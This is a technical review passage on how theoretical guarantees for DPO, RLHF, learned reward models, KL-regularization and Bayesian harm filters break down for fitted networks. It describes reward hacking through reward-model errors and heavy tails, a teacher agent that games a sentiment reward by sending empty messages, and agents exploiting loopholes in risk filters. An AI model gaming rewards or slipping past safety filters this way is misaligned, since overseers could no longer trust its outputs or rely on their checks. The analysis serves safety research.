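Gopalan and colleagues also propose a fix. Near the reference policy, the RLHF solution depends on only part of the reward. In the example, a small change in θ moves probability between responses 1 and 2 and leaves the probability of response 3 almost unchanged, so only the difference r₁ − r₂ matters. The best small step is θ = (r₁ − r₂)/(2β), which is −0.5 at β = 1.

Their method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each response. It allows only corrections that would leave this local RLHF solution unchanged, so in the example responses 1 and 2 must get the same correction. Raising both by 1.5 and setting θ = −0.5 gives rewards of 1, 2 and 0, which match all the true differences. The number of comparisons for each pair no longer matters, as long as the data determine r₁ − r₂.

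The theory behind this holds only when β is large enough that the policy barely moves. At β = 1, AuxDPO's θ of −0.5 is about half the exact value of −0.995, and its mean reward is 2.20 instead of 2.42. At β = 10, the local formula is accurate, giving −0.050 when the exact value is about −0.053, but the mean reward rises only from 2 to 2.02.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models and two benchmarks, measuring how often a model scored the better of two responses higher. The table gives the percentage change in this accuracy relative to the untrained model, first for DPO and then for AuxDPO. "Same source" means they trained on 80% of the benchmark and tested on the rest. "Other source" means they trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference data set.

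| Model | MMLU-Pro, same source | MMLU-Pro, other source | RewardBench 2, same source | RewardBench 2, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 57.1, 63.3 | 8.2, 14.3 | 56.0, 66.7 | 14.3, 32.4 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 39.6, 45.8 | 6.3, 12.5 | 77.2, 86.4 | 14.1, 43.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.1, 61.8 | 11.3, 22.2 | 55.1, 65.3 | −8.2, 18.4 |

AuxDPO did better than DPO in all twelve comparisons, and it also helped when the models had to write answers. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama3.1-8B answered 39.3% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO, up from 25.4% before training.

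These are good results for the method, but they are weak evidence for the explanation because the experiments include no two-stage RLHF and so do not show that AuxDPO gets closer to the RLHF solution. Also, AuxDPO learns two corrections for each training pair, and these must satisfy one equation for each weight of the network. Gopalan and colleagues note that there are usually far more weights than pairs. Unless the gradients for different training responses are linearly dependent, the only corrections that meet the condition exactly are zero, which reduces AuxDPO to DPO. The code enforces the condition through a penalty, so the corrections need not be zero, but they may help for some other reason, such as absorbing mistakes in individual labels.

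### Responses missing from the data

DPO can also fail if the data do not cover all the responses, even when the policy can be any distribution. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the reference policy gives positive probability to two responses and none to a third. Suppose β is 0.1 and DPO learns implicit rewards for the first two that are only 0.01 too low. Their probabilities are then too low by a factor of e^−0.1, and the missing 9.5% goes to the third response, about which there are no data. This makes the policy's divergence from the reference infinite, so its score is minus infinity.

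Real language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero. If the reference gives the third response a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the penalty is about 0.4 instead of infinite. But the third response could still be harmful.

RLHF guards against this because it measures the divergence on responses that the current model generates, so the measured divergence would rise as soon as the third response became common. Song and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall is at most on the order of C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference policy's responses and C is the largest factor by which any policy can increase a response's probability relative to the reference. For RLHF with bounded rewards, C only has to cover policies within a certain divergence of the reference, but it can still be very large. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the ideal policy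 can make a response up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as the reference does.

Gopalan and colleagues point out that DPO fails in their example even though C is only 3. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that ε is small. A class that cannot express the true reward may not be able to make ε small. Capacity and coverage are separate conditions, and DPO needs both. The claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent requires even more, because the implicit reward must be exact for every response. Song and colleagues call this unrealistic for supervised learning, which at best controls the average error on the training distribution.

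They also tested how much coverage matters in practice. Their method, HyPO, adds to DPO a penalty on divergence, computed from the model's own responses. In summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the GPT-4-judged win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the divergence from 69 to 49. Its win rate was still lower than that of RLHF with PPO, so DPO's lack of this penalty probably explains only part of the gap between DPO and PPO.

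### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends on how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses change relative to each other, so it can improve while both fall. If training takes the preferred response from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 0.5%, the preferred response becomes ten times as likely as the rejected one, but 14.5% of the total probability has moved to responses that nobody compared. A fall in the probability of preferred responses during training is called *likelihood displacement*.

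If the policy is a table with a separate score for each response, a small gradient step on a single pair always makes the preferred response more likely, because it raises that response's score and lowers the other's by the same amount. In a network, the two responses share weights, so a step can affect both of them and many others.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that probability can move from the preferred response to responses with the opposite meaning, and that training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it less safe. The paper traces the problem to pairs in which the network's internal representations of the preferred and rejected responses are too similar. Filtering out the most similar pairs prevented the loss of safety.

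Song and colleagues argue that likelihood displacement can also be desirable. Suppose a prompt has three responses with rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, and the policy's score for the second is always the average of its scores for the other two. (In their own version, the rewards are reversed, so the data include the best response.) The data compare only the first two responses. DPO with β = 1 learns to score the second response 4.5 above the first, and the averaging constraint then puts the third 4.5 above the second. If all three start with equal probability, the third rises to 99%, while the preferred response in the data falls from 33% to 1%.

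Here the policy correctly shifts toward the third response, which is the best one, even though it never appears in the data. But if the third response were harmful, the data and the trained policy would be exactly the same. Whether the shift helps depends on whether the true reward follows the pattern built into the class.

A table does not solve this problem, because it has no pattern that extends to unseen responses. In a simulation with 500 independent responses, half of them covered by the data, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses regardless of their quality. With linear features and suitable data, both DPO and RLHF found the best response even when it was not in the data. A fitted approximation can therefore do better than the idealized table in this case.

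### When the reward is easier to learn than the policy

In the one-parameter example, RLHF does better only because its reward model can represent more than the policy can. If the reward model were also limited to rewards of the form (θ, −θ, 0), it would learn (1, −1, 0) from comparisons of responses 1 and 3. Reinforcement learning would then find θ = 1, as DPO does.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this to unlimited data and exact optimization. If only the policy class is too small, RLHF is at least as good as DPO and sometimes strictly better. If only the reward model is too small, the order reverses, because RLHF then optimizes the wrong reward. If both are too small, the two methods tie when the limitations are the same, but either can win when they differ. Collecting new comparisons from the current policy, as *online*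 DPO does, does not always close the gap when the policy class is too small.

Shi and colleagues checked these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF beat online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model, online DPO did better. Freezing layers also changes how training proceeds, so the experiment does not isolate capacity perfectly. Even when they trained the whole policy with the true reward, RLHF pulled ahead as they scaled up the rewards. They attribute this to the online DPO objective differing more from the RLHF objective when rewards are large.

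They also expect the policy to be the weaker part more often, because it needs the token-by-token value function described earlier, while a reward model only scores finished responses. This also makes the policy harder to learn from limited data. For a task with two-token responses in which k of d features affect the reward of the first token, they prove that with n comparisons, a reward model's error can fall as fast as k log(d)/n, while DPO's error is at least on the order of d/n. If 5% of 4,096 features matter, DPO's error is about 2.4 times as large, ignoring constants.

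*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives most emphasis to this difficulty of learning from limited data. It proves that RLHF and DPO give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, and if the policy class contains the best policy of any kind. The researchers then tried to recreate these conditions in summarization. The reward model and the policy started from the same network and used the same data, and the same optimizer trained the policy in both methods. Using the reward model to label new responses still raised the win rate by 10 to 12 percentage points over ordinary DPO, for every amount of data they tried.

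Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts on which the reward model labeled responses hardly helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimization easier. The gap also remained when all the comparisons came from the starting model. They found most support for the view that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model learns more from the same data. The gap shrank to about one point when the summaries had only two words. It disappeared when the reward was overlap with a human-written reference summary, a reward that is as hard to learn as writing the summary itself.

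The two-word result also fits the other explanations, because short responses are easier for a policy to represent and for the data to cover. The overlap result is more informative, since the summaries kept their usual length. It fits both a difference in learning difficulty and Shi and colleagues' case in which the reward model is too weak. More data could separate these two explanations, because Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to vanish with enough comparisons, while a gap due to limited capacity would remain. Their largest data set was too small to test this.

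### A poor reference policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails if the reference policy favors the worse response strongly enough. Their explanation involves neither capacity nor coverage.

For example, suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference policy makes the worse one 20 times as likely as the better one, the reward difference is 1, and β = 1. The RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of the better response by e, so the worse response still has a probability of 88%. DPO with unlimited data and an unrestricted policy gives the same result. The closed-form solution and the derivation of DPO hold whether or not the optimum ranks the responses correctly.

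The condition that Yang and colleagues identify therefore shows when the shared objective gives a bad answer, rather than when the two methods differ. It is a useful warning about small rewards and poor reference policies. Their proposed fix adds constraints that favor the preferred response, but a larger network would not help, because the idealized object itself has the problem. Yang and colleagues also show that DPO's gradient weakens as the model moves away from the reference, which could make training stop early. This is an optimization problem that would not appear in the exact minimum.

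### Are large models close to unrestricted?

The main defense of DPO is Zhang and colleagues' argument for a small parametrization gap, which is that a very large network may represent distributions near the reference almost exactly. Yang and colleagues assume this in their proofs, expecting the approximation error to be small for networks with more parameters than necessary. Their assumption covers only the pairs in the data set.

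For those pairs, the counting argument about AuxDPO supports the defense. If a model has more weights than training responses and the responses' gradients are linearly independent, small changes to the weights can produce any combination of small implicit rewards on those responses. The three-response example has only one weight for three responses, so it is far more restricted than a language model is on its training data. But all possible prompts and responses together outnumber a language model's weights, and the model's behavior across them depends on how it generalizes.

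Predicted safety gains closely matched measured gains in Huang and colleagues' one-shot experiment, which also supports the defense. But a model can match an average score without matching the distribution. In Rafailov and colleagues' movie-review experiment, DPO beat PPO even when PPO had the true reward, so for a model the size of GPT-2 Large, the optimizer mattered more than any limit on what DPO could represent.

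Other evidence is less favorable. The local theory behind AuxDPO assumes a divergence from the reference close to zero, but the models that Song and colleagues trained with DPO had an average divergence of 45 for the smaller model and 69 for the larger, on summaries of at most 53 tokens. Developers also restrict the policy to save memory. Song and colleagues trained their summarization models through low-rank updates to the weights, and trained only the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter chat model. The number of weights in the full network does not measure the capacity of a policy trained this way.

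A more direct test would measure whether the gap between DPO and RLHF shrinks as the model grows, using a known reward and as many comparisons as needed. Shi and colleagues used a known reward but only one model size.

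## Learned reward, cost and reference models in place of the true ones

The comparison of DPO with RLHF mostly assumed that RLHF had a correct reward model. In practice, developers fit the reward model to a limited number of human preference judgments. Even if the policy can be any distribution and training finds the exact optimum, the result is optimal only for the learned reward. Learned safety scores and reference policies that imitate people the developers trust have the same problem.

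### How a reward error changes the policy

When the learned reward r̂ replaces the true one, the closed-form optimum weights each response by exp(r̂/β). If r̂ is too high by e on one response and correct on all the others, the odds of that response are too high by a factor of exp(e/β). For e = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 148.

For example, suppose ordinary answers to a prompt have a true reward of 0.5, and a harmful answer has a true reward of 0. The reference model gives the harmful answer 0.1% of the time. With the true reward and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would give it about 7 times in a million. If the learned reward for the harmful answer is 0.5, the optimal policy would give it 0.1% of the time. If the learned reward is 1, it would do so 13% of the time.

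An error of 1 on the harmful answer adds only 0.001 to the average error over the reference model's responses.

### Low training error and high regret

A policy's *regret* is how far its true reward falls short of the best possible. Fluri and others (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can have arbitrarily low training error and still permit a policy with high regret.

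A simple example uses the same two kinds of answer without regularization. If the harmful answer has probability q in the training data, a reward model that gives it a score of 1 and is correct everywhere else has an average error of q. The optimal policy for this model always gives the harmful answer, so its regret is 0.5, the largest possible here. A small enough q meets any positive error target without changing the regret.

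The construction needs a bad policy whose responses are rare in the training data, and a reward class containing a function that is too high on those responses and accurate elsewhere. It also relies on choosing the data distribution after the error target. If the data distribution is fixed and gives every response a probability of at least q, an average error of ε limits each single error to ε/q. The regret is then at most 2ε/q, so a low enough training error guarantees low regret. But at least one of the 10³⁰ ten-word texts from the earlier counting argument has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ or less, so keeping this bound below 0.1 would require an average error below 10⁻³¹.

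Regularization restores a weaker link between training error and regret. If learned rewards lie between 0 and 1, the closed-form optimum makes no response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference model does. The average error on the trained policy's responses is therefore at most exp(1/β) times the average error on the reference model's responses. At β = 0.1 the factor is 22,026, so the bound guarantees an average error below 0.01 on the policy's responses only if the average on the reference model's responses is below about 0.0000005. At β = 1 the factor is 2.7, but the policy can then improve very little on the reference. If learned rewards have no upper limit, the factor can be arbitrarily large.

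### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study unbounded rewards, writing the learned reward as a response's true quality plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed over the reference model's responses, some policies have an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If true quality is light-tailed, the heavy tail comes from the error, and these policies are hardly better than the reference.

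Suppose the error exceeds t with probability t⁻³, so one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time raises its average learned reward by at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.15. A policy whose errors exceed a million in 0.001% of responses also gains at least 10, with a divergence of 0.0003. If the tail were light, with probability e⁻ᵗ instead, the first policy would have a divergence of about 10.

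These theorems show that such policies exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as β goes to zero.

The positive result requires the error to be independent of quality. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one unit of average quality and is zero for all others. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for them cannot raise average quality much above 1. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains earlier experiments in which true quality eventually fell as training raised the learned reward.

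They also measured the tails of two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat scores that were roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. They then searched for text that scored unusually high. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, with a divergence of about 13. These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart is not a problem for that model, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Light-tailed scores also do not show that quality and error are independent.

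Bounding the reward rules out heavy tails but can introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent would ignore very large gains and losses if its reward were clipped.

### Pessimism and coverage

A short calculation shows which reward errors matter. Let π̂ be the best policy for the learned reward r̂, and π* the best policy for the true reward r. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π* under r̂, its shortfall under the true reward, with the KL penalty included, is at most

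E_π*[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r].

The first term is small if the reward model is accurate on the ideal policy's responses. The second is the reward model's overestimate on the optimized policy's responses. A *pessimistic* reward model, one that never overestimates, makes the second term zero or negative. The data then have to cover only one good policy instead of every policy that optimization might produce.

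*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model toward pessimism and then optimizes a policy against it without a KL penalty. The paper proves that if the true reward is realizable, the trained policy does about as well as any rejection-sampling policy that the data cover. Rejection sampling draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gets pessimism by adding the *χ²-divergence* to the penalty. This is the average of (π/π_ref)² over the reference model's responses, minus 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under π is at most √(1+χ²) times the root-mean-square error under the reference. For the policy that gives the harmful answer 13% of the time, this bound is 0.132, and the actual average error is 0.129.

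KL divergence is much less sensitive to rare responses than χ²-divergence. If a policy raises the probability of a response from one in a million to 50%, the KL divergence is only 6.2, but the χ²-divergence is about 250,000.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) updates the reward model as the policy changes. It gives more weight to training examples that the current policy is more likely to produce, and bounds the error of the reweighted fit. But reweighting cannot help with a response that is missing from the data. If a harmful answer has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each sampled response, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of not containing it. Even if the sample does contain it, the weights in this example are so uneven that the 1,000 responses carry about as much information as 57 unweighted ones.

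*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects regret to a deep network's average error, assuming a *margin condition*, which limits how often the best action is only slightly better than the second best. This result is consistent with the construction above because the paper's error measure adds up the squared errors of all actions for each prompt, however rare those actions are in the data. The harmful answer's error of 1 would count in full instead of adding only 0.001. However, no one can measure this sum when there are 10³⁰ possible responses.

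### SACPO's uncertainty bound

Developers could allow for the uncertainty in a learned score if they knew how large it was for each response. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) uses such an uncertainty to bound safety violations. Its method, SACPO, trains a language model first for helpfulness and then for safety, with the helpful model as the reference in the second stage. For unrestricted policies, this gives the same optimum as training for both at once, because exp(a + b) = exp(a) exp(b), so the order of the stages does not matter in theory.

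They assume that the true reward and safety scores are linear functions of known features φ(x, y), with weights of length at most B and features of length at most 1. The difference between the learned and true safety scores is then at most

α √(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ)

for every prompt and response at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The matrix Σ adds up how much the features differed in the training comparisons, in every direction. The square root is therefore large for a response whose features point in a direction that the comparisons hardly varied. The factor α depends on B, δ and the number of features.

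Let u_r and u_g be the resulting uncertainties in reward and safety. If the trained policy meets the limit according to the learned safety score, and its price λ on violations is correct, the true violation is at most

E_π*[u_g exp(2(u_r + λu_g)/β)].

With β = 0.1, a Lagrange multiplier of 1 and both uncertainties at 0.05 for every response, this bound is 0.37. If both uncertainties are 0.1, it rises to 5.5. That is uninformative when B = 1, because safety scores then lie between −1 and 1 and no violation can exceed 2. Some of the experiments used β = 0.01, for which uncertainties of 0.05 give a bound of 24 million.

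The exponential appears because the bound averages over the ideal policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. A developer who has the trained policy π can avoid the exponential by averaging over π's own responses. The true safety score is at least the learned score minus u_g, so if the average learned score is at least the limit, the violation is at most E_π[u_g]. With an uncertainty of 0.05 everywhere, the violation is at most 0.05 at any β. This simpler bound also holds for any fitted network, because it does not assume that π is the closed-form optimum.

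### Can anyone compute this uncertainty for a language model?

When the reward model is a linear layer on a frozen network, the square root is easy to compute. A 7-billion-parameter model typically has 4,096 features in its last layer, so Σ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

The factor α is a bigger problem. For pairwise comparisons with B = 1, it is on the order of 5√4,096, or about 330, ignoring the theorem's unspecified constant. Suppose 30,000 comparisons, roughly as many as SACPO used, vary all the features equally, with differences of length 1. The square root is then about 0.37, and the uncertainty is about 120 on a scale from −1 to 1. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.05 would take about 170 billion comparisons.

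The linear assumption is also hard to justify. If a safe and an unsafe response have the same features, any linear function of those features gives them the same value, and the formula can still give a small uncertainty for both. Developers also usually train the whole network, which changes the features.

In their main experiments, Wachi and colleagues report win rates instead of values of the bound. GPT-4 judged models that SACPO had trained from Alpaca-7B to be more helpful and less harmful than models trained with an earlier primal-dual method. The order of the two stages usually made little difference, but the difference was noticeable at one setting. Wachi and colleagues suggest that limited capacity or incomplete optimization may be the cause. The experiments support SACPO as a training method, but they don't show that its safety bound is informative.

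### Staying close to a trusted person, or to an imitation

A KL penalty can also protect against reward errors that nobody has found, if the reference policy is trustworthy. Suppose a trusted person would take some harmful action with probability one in a billion. A policy whose divergence from that person's policy is at most 1 takes the action with probability at most about 6%. If the person would never take the action, a policy with finite divergence never takes it either.

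Developers do not have the person's policy, so they use a model trained to imitate it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that the protection may then disappear. (This is Michael Cohen, not the Cohen who worked on randomized smoothing.)

One reason is that KL divergence depends on direction. Imitation training keeps the divergence from the person to the imitation small. If the person never takes the harmful action and the imitation takes it 1% of the time, that divergence is only 0.01. For a policy that takes the action 20% of the time, the divergence from the policy to the imitation is 0.43, but the divergence from the policy to the person is infinite.

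Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, an exact Bayesian that averages over all computable predictors, with more weight on shorter programs. For each predictor of the person's behavior, another makes the same predictions until some new event, such as the first day of 2030, and then predicts reward-maximizing actions. Both fit the data equally well until the event happens. If the switch adds 100 bits to the program, the imitator gives the switching predictors a total weight of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The reward-maximizing policy therefore has a divergence from the imitator of at most 100 bits (about 69 nats, the unit used elsewhere), however long it runs after the event.

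More data does not remove this problem, because it rules out only switches at events that have already happened. The simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex over time, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. A closer approximation to the exact Bayesian would not help either, because the imitator is right to be uncertain about new situations, and an agent that maximizes reward can exploit that uncertainty.

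### The silent teacher

To test part of this argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model, played the student and also served as the reference policy. A sentiment model scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the agent's reward. The agent's total divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation could not exceed 10 in some runs and 20 in others.

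With a divergence budget of 20, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, each of which earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few messages, because after those Mixtral itself predicted more empty messages. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty messages were at least as frequent even though the divergence per token was lower, so a small divergence per token can be misleading. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original model's teaching better than the agent's in 85% of comparisons at a budget of 10, and in 89% at a budget of 20.

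A divergence of 10 is enough to make a one-in-22,000 behavior certain. Cohen and colleagues think that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who stays silent, so the agent was probably farther from real people than from Mixtral. But they did not measure how often real teachers stay silent. If teachers do so more often than that, even a perfect imitation of real people would have allowed this behavior. The experiment is better evidence that simple behavior adds little divergence once it has begun. It does not test the argument's claim that reward-maximizing policies tend to be simple.

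### A pessimistic imitator

They also describe an imitator that would restore the protection. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible predictor gives it, rather than the average. If three predictors give an action probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the imitator uses 0. As long as the true predictor of the person is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy's divergence from the person is then at most its divergence from the imitator.

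These lowest probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with a probability equal to the shortfall. Requests become rare over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator for realistic problems. Cohen and colleagues mention using several trained models as a possible substitute, but are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophic outcomes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility.

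### Safety bounds for an exact posterior

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a filter that blocks dangerous actions. Each *theory* gives the probability that an action causes harm, and the *posterior* gives each theory's probability given the data. The filter's estimate is the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the total posterior of all theories ranked at or above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the filter's estimate.

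In their experiment, an agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a threshold ended the run with an explosion. There were 1,024 equally likely reward rules, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. With this prior, a guarantee with δ = 0.05 needs α below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the filter blocked nearly every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the filter usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true probability of harm was 50%. The useful settings in between had no meaningful guarantee, even though the posterior was exact.

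If a trained network replaces the exact posterior, a safety margin can cover bounded errors in the network's estimates of harm. But if an error in the posterior removes the true theory from the plausible set, the filter may estimate the risk at 1% when it is actually 90%. If the true theory has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, α would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻³², so the network would have to rank theories correctly at extremely small probabilities. Bengio and colleagues list approximation error as an open problem, including the possibility that an agent learns to find loopholes in the network's risk estimates.

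### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes *Scientist AI*, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. It would train a neural network to approximate the posterior answer to any question, which is an average over all theories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a safety argument for such a network. The network's training objective reaches its minimum only at the exact posterior.

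They assume without proof that the network converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions it receives in use. If it does, a safety margin as large as the network's error would be enough. They leave measuring this error to future work, and note that after any finite amount of training, the network may be overconfident on rare questions. If an agent independently proposes 100,000 dangerous plans, a filter that wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 100,000 has a 63% chance of approving at least one.

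The main theorem groups possible networks by training loss and doesn't require the network to be close to the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group at random initialization, and let C be the largest factor by which training increases the share in any group. The probability that training produces a dangerous network is then at most C × R. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

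They argue that R is small because causing a complex harm would require coordinated errors on many questions, and that C is small because training never rewards a network for what happens after people use its answers. But they say neither number can be computed directly in practice. Testing could show that R is large but could not prove it small. Random initialization almost never produces a network with a loss as low as a trained one's, so sampling gives the least information about the networks developers would use. The argument also leaves out harms from ordinary, uncoordinated mistakes, which are the errors to expect from a fitted approximation.

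Recent language models can approximate some posteriors well. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that without reasoning, the models it tested violated Bayes' rule. With reasoning, they gave nearly exact answers for posteriors that have a formula, after up to ten pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they handled posteriors that have no formula. The researchers could check these answers against a known posterior, but there is none for a question such as whether a new chemical process will injure someone.

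*Latent Coherence* (2026) describes a way to check a model's probabilities without knowing the true ones. A model's direct answer should equal the average of its answers under each possible explanation, weighted by the probability it gives that explanation. Suppose a model puts the risk of an accident from some action at 1%, but also gives a 10% chance that a valve is faulty and a 50% chance of an accident if it is. Those last two answers imply a risk of at least 5%, so a filter with a 2% limit would allow or block the action depending on how someone asked the question. The check can reveal errors, but a model could pass it with consistent but wrong probabilities.

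## Attaching the guarantee to the fitted approximation

If a theorem is about an exact optimum or posterior, developers still have to show that their network is close enough to it. They can avoid this step by proving or testing something about the network itself, for example by using a solver to verify a trained barrier function. They can also leave a safety margin for the network's errors, test the finished policy on fresh data, or restrict the network's structure so that a simple check proves it safe.

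### Margins for a known error

Suppose a safety limit has the form g(x) ≤ 0, where x is an action, and g changes by at most L for each unit that x moves. L is the *Lipschitz constant* of g. The controller computes an action with g(x) ≤ −ξ, but the system carries out a slightly different action x̂, at most ε away. Then

g(x̂) ≤ g(x) + Lε ≤ −ξ + Lε,

so the limit holds if the margin ξ is at least Lε. The reason for the difference does not matter. It could be rounding, a worn motor, or a network that imperfectly imitates an exact controller.

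Zhang and Mo (2026), in *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning*, tested this rule on a scheduler that divides the time on a radio channel among four sensors. Each sensor's latest reading must never be older than its deadline, here 10 time slots. In every slot, the scheduler replaces its preferred division with the nearest one that meets all the deadlines. When they added random errors of size 0.005 to the division, the scheduler missed deadlines in 47% of slots. The nearest allowed point often lies right on the boundary, where about half of all small errors lead to a violation. With a margin of at least 1.49 times the error, or about 0.0075 slots, the misses stopped. (The 1.49 is an average of L over the run, while the theorem needs the largest value.)

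Some errors are too large for any margin to cover. In another of their examples, two sensors each have a reading that is 2 slots old and a deadline of 2 slots. Giving each sensor half of the channel keeps both ages at 2. If the hardware can serve only one sensor per slot, the other reading ages to 3. Rounding the division from (½, ½) to (1, 0) moves it by 0.71, and L is 2, so the rule requires a margin of 1.4 slots. But every reading is at least 1 slot old, so a deadline of 2 allows a margin of at most 1.

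*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives a margin for linearization error. Its method, AutoSafe, mixes the learned policy's action with one from a trusted safe controller, which gets a weight of λ. The smallest safe λ has a simple formula if the clearance from danger changes linearly between the two actions. If the true clearance differs from a linear function by at most ε, interpolating between the two actions can be wrong by up to 2ε. One ε comes from the mixed action and the other from the two actions being mixed. The learned policy also acts randomly, so the formula requires the average clearance to be at least β standard deviations above zero. The linearization error also affects the standard deviation, so the full margin is 2(1+β)ε.

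For example, suppose the safe action has a clearance of 1, and the learned action has an average clearance of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Allowing a 5% risk gives β = 1.64. Without linearization error, the safe controller needs a weight of 0.23. If ε is 0.05, the margin is 0.26 and the weight rises to 0.43, so the learned policy has much less influence on the robot's actions.

AutoSafe's code does not compute this margin. Cao and colleagues assume that ε exists without measuring it, and they consider estimates of the standard deviation unreliable during training. The code instead uses a curve that raises λ from 0 in clearly safe states to 1 at the safety boundary, and training adjusts its steepness. AutoSafe had no violations in four simulated tasks with five seeds each. On a drone task it scored 741, while a filter that switched abruptly to the safe controller scored 18 and averaged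 50 violations. These results support gradual mixing with a trusted controller but do not test the margin formula.

### Where a valid ε could come from

Engineers may know ε from a number format or a motor's tolerances, and a solver can sometimes bound a small network's error in every state. Sampling is easier, but it can miss the largest error, so a margin based on a sample may be too small.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) derives a margin from the errors in a training algorithm's estimates. At each update, the algorithm estimates the policy's cost and its gradient from a set of runs. These estimates have a sampling error, which shrinks with more runs, and a bias, which does not. If the cost limit is tightened by a combination of the two and the first policy meets the tightened limit, every policy during training stays within the original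 limit with high probability.

For a network with 100,000 weights whose gradient estimates lie between −1 and 1 in each run, the formula from Mestres and colleagues requires about 440 million runs per update for a sampling error of 0.1 and a 1-in-10,000 chance of failure. They acknowledge that their experiments, on a humanoid robot and a small drone, used fewer runs than the theorem requires, and that they have no tight bounds on the biases. Their policies still violated the limits less often than policies trained with ordinary PPO. The theorem shows that a sufficient margin exists, but an engineer would not know how large to make it.

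### Testing the finished policy

A developer who cannot bound the error everywhere can freeze the policy and measure how often it fails. Suppose it completes 300 independent trials without a violation. If its true violation rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1−p)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% at p = 1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. At the same confidence, n trials without a violation give an upper bound of about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials.

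This calculation does not depend on the network's size or how it was trained. If the trials use the deployed hardware and software, their results include the effects of limited capacity, limited data, incomplete training and rounding. The trials also run through the states this policy reaches, so an error affects the results more if the policy tends to steer toward states where it occurs.

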